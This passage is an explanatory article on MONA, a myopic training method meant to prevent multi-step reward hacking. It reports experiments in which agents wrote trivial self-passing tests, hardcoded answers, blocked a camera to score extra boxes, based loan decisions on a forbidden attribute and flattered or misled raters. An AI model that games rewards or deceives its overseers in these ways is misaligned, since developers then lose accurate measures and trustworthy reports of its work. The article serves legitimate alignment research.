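If the adviser persuades the saver to judge her plan by the adviser's own reports, MONA, like any myopic training, gives that step no credit for the glowing reports that follow. A rater who doesn't recognize the scheme may still find it odd that an adviser wants to grade itself, and if she scores the step below an honest explanation, training favours the explanation.

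### What the theorem covers

According to the paper's main theorem, an ordinarily trained agent choosing an action has a control incentive over the state that the action immediately affects, every later state, and every reward from that step onwards. A MONA agent has a control incentive only over the immediate state and the reward and approval for the current step.

The proof uses a causal diagram. Under ordinary training, every later state lies on a path of arrows from the action to a reward that counts towards the objective. Under MONA, no later reward counts, so no such path runs through a later state.

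The theorem does not remove the incentive to mislead the rater about the current step. The adviser can still gain by making its current reply sound better than it is, but not by making the saver easier to impress next month.

Knowing what training rewards is also not enough to tell how the trained agent will behave. In the post accompanying the MONA paper, Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA comes with no guarantees. Raters might happen to like each step towards a hack better than the alternatives. An agent might also acquire goals of its own and take a step that commits its later self to them, even though training never rewarded this.

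A longer horizon also doesn't always produce more reward. Suppose an agent chooses between two paths of three steps. The first gives rewards of 1, −10 and then 100, for a total of 91, and the second gives −1, 10 and then −100, for a total of −91. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path because 1 is more than −1. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the second. The paper uses an example with these totals to show why the researchers could not prove that myopic training rules out a whole class of hacks. A myopic agent can still follow a long-term plan by chance if the plan's first steps have high rewards.

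### Tests that are easy to pass

The test-writing experiment imitates a situation in which developers can't fully check an agent's work and rely on the agent to help measure it. The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a programming problem in plain language. In its first step it wrote ten tests for a solution, and in its second it wrote a program.

A frozen copy of the same language model scored the tests. Its instructions were to check whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the whole problem. The program's reward was the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The score for the tests had a tenth of the weight of the program's score.

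An agent can do well under these rules by writing correct tests that almost any program would pass. Suppose varied tests get 0.95 from the rater and the program passes 80% of them, while trivial tests get 0.85 and the program passes them all. These scores are invented, and the table ignores the length penalty.

| Tests | Weighted test score | Program score | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
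|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 0.095 | 0.80 | 0.895 | 0.095 |
| Trivial | 0.085 | 1.00 | 1.085 | 0.085 |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they make the second step easier. MONA favours the varied ones, even though the rater prefers them only slightly.

The researchers trained the agent ten times with each method, using different random seeds and the same rewards. The only difference was whether the reward for the program also counted towards the tests. They then ran the programs on ten to twenty tests per problem that the agent had never seen. The ordinarily trained agents earned more training reward than the MONA agents, but their programs did badly on these hidden tests, while the MONA agents' programs did better.

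After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents wrote reasonable code. But for a problem about capitalizing the first and last letters of each word, the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA agent also tested whole sentences. By about 500 steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested a list that was already in order and wrote a program that returned the list unchanged, while the MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Later, the ordinary agent's programs returned a constant.

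Gemini already wrote good code, so the researchers took the unusual step of telling it to act as a bad programmer and write incorrect solutions, which left room for training to improve it. They believe these instructions affected the learning in subtle ways.

### Why MONA did not learn trivial tests

Trivial tests are correct, so a rater who cared only about correctness should have given them full marks. Filan asked about this when he interviewed David Lindner, one of the researchers, for AXRP. Lindner replied that MONA would then have pushed the agent neither towards trivial tests nor away from them, so the result would have depended on what the model tended to write before training. Filan pointed out that trivial tests are the shortest, and the model might therefore produce them easily.

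Lindner thought the rater had probably also given fuller tests higher ratings, despite its instructions, and that this was the main reason MONA avoided the trivial ones. The team had not run the experiment with a rater that judged correctness alone. He considered the biased rater more realistic, since a person who can't judge tests well would still find ten copies of the same test strange.

The same bias was present in ordinary training, where it was too weak to outweigh the easier second step. The experiment therefore supports the claim that MONA prevents a multi-step hack if the rater likes the hack's first step at least slightly less than an honest alternative, for whatever reason. If the rater likes both equally, MONA gives no protection beyond the model's original tendencies.

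### A camera and two boxes

The researchers found it too hard to design long tasks for language models in which hacking would be easy to see. They therefore studied longer plans in a small grid world called Camera Dropbox. An agent moves around a four-by-four board with two boxes and a hole. It earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 for every step. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole.

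If the intended behaviour takes 8 steps and the hack takes 20, the agent earns 0.92 for the first and 1.80 for the second. An agent that plans far enough ahead will choose the hack.

The researchers simulated a rater with foresight by calculating the best way to push in exactly one box and approving each step according to how well someone following that plan could do afterwards. They varied the optimization horizon and added random errors to the approval. With a horizon of one step and accurate approval, the agent pushed in a single box. As the horizon grew, blocking the camera became more common.

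When the approval was noisier, the agent needed a longer horizon to solve the task reliably. Even when the approval had large errors, the researchers could find a horizon long enough for good performance but too short for the hack. An agent that received no approval also needed a longer horizon, but it avoided hacking better than one with very noisy approval.

In a variant with four partly transparent boxes, the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be without causing hacking. A real developer won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so the researchers advise a cautious guess.

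They also started one set of runs with an agent that already blocked the camera every time. Training with MONA removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it took to teach a new agent the intended behaviour. MONA can therefore remove the hack after an agent has learned it, as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

The rater had a large advantage in this experiment, because the researchers calculated approval from a rule that penalized the second box, and the rule already reflected what the designers wanted. The researchers also expected ordinary training to produce hacking in all the tasks, so the results show what MONA does about hacking but not how common hacking is. In another environment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of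 coordinating but settled on none, and the researchers reported the experiment as inconclusive.

### A short horizon with an outcome inside the approval

In a third task, an agent reviewed loan applications. Under ordinary training, but not under MONA, its decisions came to depend on an attribute of the applicant that it was not supposed to use.

The researchers then used this task to test whether myopic training is enough by itself. The agent summarizes the loan application in its first step and decides on the loan in its second. In the main experiment, a language model read the summary and gave the approval for it. In the new test, the researchers gave the summary to a frozen decision-maker, a model that training did not change. This model accepted or rejected the application, and the score for its decision became the approval for the summary.

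The training was still myopic, since the summary got credit only for its own approval. But the decisions soon depended on the forbidden attribute again. When the researchers changed only that attribute in an application, the decisions changed too.

The scoring explains why. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The researchers built the data so that the permitted information gave the right answer 70% of the time, while the forbidden attribute always gave it. A decision-maker who uses only permitted information therefore averages 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If a different summary leads the frozen model to the right answer 85% of the time, the average rises to 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7, and the summary immediately gets 0.3 more approval. Training doesn't need to pass any later reward back to the first step, because the approval already includes the outcome.

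Freezing the decision-maker prevents the agent from training a later version of itself to cooperate with a scheme. But training can still produce summaries that exploit the frozen model's existing tendencies.

A related measurement complicates the main loan result. The researchers had a frozen model make the decisions using the ordinarily trained agent's summaries. Early in training, the agent's hack needed little coordination between its two steps, so the frozen model's decisions scored nearly as well as the agent's own. The researchers describe this first hack as closer to a single-step one. Later the agent found a better hack that did require coordination.

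### Decoupled approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe the frozen decision-maker as conceptually related to decoupled approval, which Jonathan Uesato and others proposed in 2020 in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. In that method, the agent takes one action but asks for feedback on a second, independently drawn action. If the action it takes corrupts the feedback, the corruption doesn't favour that action in particular.

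Suppose a rater would give a frank reply 0.6 and a flattering one 0.4, but being flattered raises the next rating she gives by 0.3. If she rates the reply she has just received, the flattering one scores 0.7 and the frank one 0.6. Suppose instead that the system sends her one of the two replies at random and asks her to rate another, drawn separately. She has then been flattered half of the time, whichever reply she is rating, so each reply gains 0.15 on average. The frank one now scores 0.75 and the flattering one 0.55.

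Decoupled approval protects ratings from being corrupted by the action taken. MONA does not, but it removes the reward for preparing to corrupt later ratings. The researchers see both methods as ways to guide an agent's foresight by something other than its own future reward, but say that decoupled approval makes stronger assumptions. One of those assumptions is hard to meet in question answering, because a rater can't judge an answer without reading it.

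### Six ways to construct approval

Approval can depend on outcomes to varying degrees. The paper ranks six ways of constructing it roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| 1. The rater predicts how much the step would help her finish the task herself | Excludes plans that she couldn't carry out |
| 2. The rater predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues, without seeing what it does next | Excludes steps whose value she can't see |
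| 3. The rater relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or a research team | The prediction may reflect a high score but not the bad way of getting it |
| 4. The rater finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and the result becomes the approval | The step may nudge her into completing a hack without realizing it |
| 5. The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Rewards any hack that works in the simulator |
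| 6. The agent finishes the task in reality | The same as ordinary training |

The researchers expect the second construction to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. It is less restrictive than the first because people can often judge a plan they couldn't have made or carried out. The frozen decision-maker illustrates the problem with the fourth construction, using a model in place of the rater.

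Prediction markets show how hard it is to separate approval from outcomes. The paper first lists them as a usable source of approval, since they forecast an outcome without observing it. Later it warns that traders in the loan task might realize that the agent's decisions would depend on the forbidden attribute and therefore score well. The traders would then bet on a high score, and the rater would approve the step without learning why. The post that accompanied the paper still allowed markets, but within a few months the researchers had ruled out approval based on any highly accurate forecast of the outcome, because it would restore the incentive for multi-step hacking.

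On AXRP, Lindner described this as outcome reward leaking into the approval. He and Filan worked out when it happens. Suppose every rater gives an honest step 0.6, and a scheming step will later produce a measured outcome of 1. A rater who doesn't foresee that outcome finds the scheming step pointless and gives it 0.2. A rater who foresees both the outcome and the scheme gives it 0.1. Only a rater who foresees the outcome but not the scheme prefers the scheming step, giving it 1. Raters who get better at predicting outcomes can therefore become less safe until they can also recognize the scheme.

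Lindner thought few raters would predict the future well but miss how it comes about, because he found such a person hard to imagine. Filan suggested that this would be normal if an agent set up a company or wrote a program to pursue some target. The rater could tell that the target would probably be met, but couldn't work out how. Lindner agreed that if she approved for that reason, she would be rewarding the outcome in advance. Filan doubted that a rule against creating such companies or programs would help, since it is often hard to notice that you are creating one.

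Outcomes can also influence approval through the rater's training. A commenter on the researchers' post suggested letting a weaker, trusted model act on a stronger model's advice and learn which advice works. Someone replied that a weaker model trained to succeed at the task would learn to accept whatever the stronger model suggested, and would no longer limit it.

The researchers let the rater see some consequences. Shah, one of the paper's authors, who had defended approval against Ngo in 2020, recommended that someone supervising an agent on a computer see the screen that appears right after each action. He thought this was safe and would likely prevent many silly errors. If the agent opens a restaurant's menu when it should be booking a table, the rater can see the mistake and approve of going back.

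### A rater that had to learn

Nobody can calculate perfect approval for a real task, so the rater will usually be a person or a trained model. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) tested trained raters in the grid world. Heath is an independent researcher, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

Heath first examined the original team's released results. With ordinary training, the agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and did what the designers wanted in 7.7%. With MONA and accurate approval, it never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. Heath confirmed these figures from the released data, not through a new training run.

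In the new experiments, one small model estimated the probability that a step belonged to intended behaviour, and another the probability that it belonged to a hack. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities. In the best run, the agent never hacked but did what the designers wanted only 11.9% of the time.

Most of the time the agent failed to push a box into the hole, which it also needed to do to cheat. Its training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Longer training might have taught it to do the task or to block the camera. Heath also notes that the approval may have been too weak to teach anything, in which case the absence of hacking is little evidence about MONA. Most settings had only one run. The study provides a way to test learned approval, but so far no evidence that it can make an agent both safe and competent.

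### The dispute over hindsight ratings

Farquhar and colleagues accept that RLHS, in which raters see simulated consequences, addresses sycophancy. But they argue that hindsight makes multi-step hacking possible again, citing the frozen decision-maker as an example. For systems much more capable than people, they would keep ratings based on foresight and counter single-step hacks with other methods, such as AI assistance for raters.

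The comparison partly holds because the simulated customer in RLHS is in the same position as the frozen decision-maker. She reads what the adviser wrote and acts on it, and the result affects the adviser's rating. Training can therefore favour whatever wording leads her to the result the rater likes.

Whether this is a hack depends on what the outcome measures. In the loan task, the score favoured decisions based on the forbidden attribute, so approval that included the score had to favour them too. In the RLHS shop, the outcome showed whether a product met the customer's stated need, and an adviser is supposed to lead her to a product that does. The loan test shows that hindsight can bring a flaw in the outcome measure into the approval, but not that hindsight causes hacking when the measure is sound.

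RLHS also has two safeguards that the loan test lacked. First, its world model can simulate the facts about a product without using the conversation, so the adviser can't influence those facts, although it can still influence the customer's decision. Second, a rater reads the conversation and the result before judging, whereas the loan score became approval automatically. The rater can mark down an adviser that reached a good result in a bad way, but only if she notices, and MONA is meant to avoid relying on raters to notice.

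Suppose an adviser suggests that the customer check her purchases with the adviser's own app. If a rater finds this slightly odd on reading it and gives it 0.4, against 0.5 for a plain reply, MONA discourages the suggestion. A hindsight rater might give it 0.9 if a simulation shows the app reporting a perfect purchase. If the simulation shows the product's real features instead, the suggestion gains nothing. An RLHS designer therefore has to make sure that the simulation shows facts, not readings from an instrument the adviser can influence.

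MONA has the opposite weakness of not preventing deception that earns approval immediately. Liang and colleagues' immediate ratings were a form of foresight approval, and they rewarded advisers who misled customers about products. Shortening the horizon would not have removed a false claim that a television has 8K, because such a claim earns approval at once. Farquhar and colleagues leave this problem to other methods, and RLHS was designed for it. They did not test RLHS, and the loan experiment can't show which approach would do better on a task that allows both kinds of hack.

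### Hacks within one step

The researchers saw a single-step hack in their own experiment. Some agents wrote good tests and then a program that recognized each test's input and returned a stored answer. MONA has no effect on this, but the penalty for length removed the benefit. If each stored answer takes 50 characters, ten of them reduce the reward by 10 × 50 × 0.002 = 1, which is the entire reward for passing every test.

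The researchers consider such hacks easier to deal with because, in one step, an agent has fewer ways to deceive a rater, has less opportunity to do damage, and can't gradually lead the rater into situations that nobody understands. They advise developers to make each step as large as a rater can judge accurately, and no larger. They acknowledge that these steps might be quite small for very capable systems.

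A commenter worried that an agent trained on a judge's opinion of every action would learn to please the judge and become useless. Shah expected a weak agent to be somewhat inefficient but still able to do its work, because a rater who wrongly approves one click can correct the mistake at the next. According to another reply, it is harder to mislead a person about a single step than about the result of a task that took weeks, and debates between AI systems could help the person judge steps in very long tasks.

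### Strategies that the rater can't foresee

MONA also gives up good strategies if the rater can't see why they are good. The paper's example is AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move looked like a blunder to top players, who understood only after the game that it was brilliant. A rater would probably have given it low approval, so an agent trained with MONA would have struggled to learn it.

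Filan, who follows computer Go, thought the example was weaker than it looks. Lee did not dismiss the move when he saw it, and the commentators found it unusual but seemed to make some sense of it. Filan thought some opening moves discovered by Go programs were better examples, since their value becomes clear only about ten moves later. Even then, a rater could learn to approve of them by looking ten moves ahead, which is a small part of a typical game of around 200 moves. Lindner added that a team of experts could debate a surprising move before rating it.

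The loss therefore depends on how much easier it is to judge a step than to invent it. Lindner often recognizes a research proposal as excellent although he would never have thought of it, and he expects an agent trained on such judgments to become a better researcher than he is. The paper proves a limited version of this claim. If the approval for each step equals the reward an expert could expect to earn by taking over afterwards, and training succeeds completely, the MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert would. For example, an expert might usually choose a step after which she can expect a reward of 0.6, but recognize that she could expect 0.7 after a different step. An agent that imitates her would get 0.6, while a MONA agent would get 0.7.

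Filan proposed training a Go program on the judgments of a good amateur and measuring how much stronger than the amateur it becomes. Lindner liked the idea. In the test-writing and loan experiments, MONA did better than ordinary training by the standard the designers cared about, but those experiments had flawed rewards. Ordinary training doesn't have that disadvantage in a game like Go, where the designers want the program to win and can reward it for winning.

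In 2025, the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, which they thought too weak to justify the possible loss of performance. They recommended better monitoring first, except for developers who could not tolerate even rare hidden failures. By then the core team had moved on to other work, and Shah hoped that others would test the method on tasks not chosen for being easy to hack.
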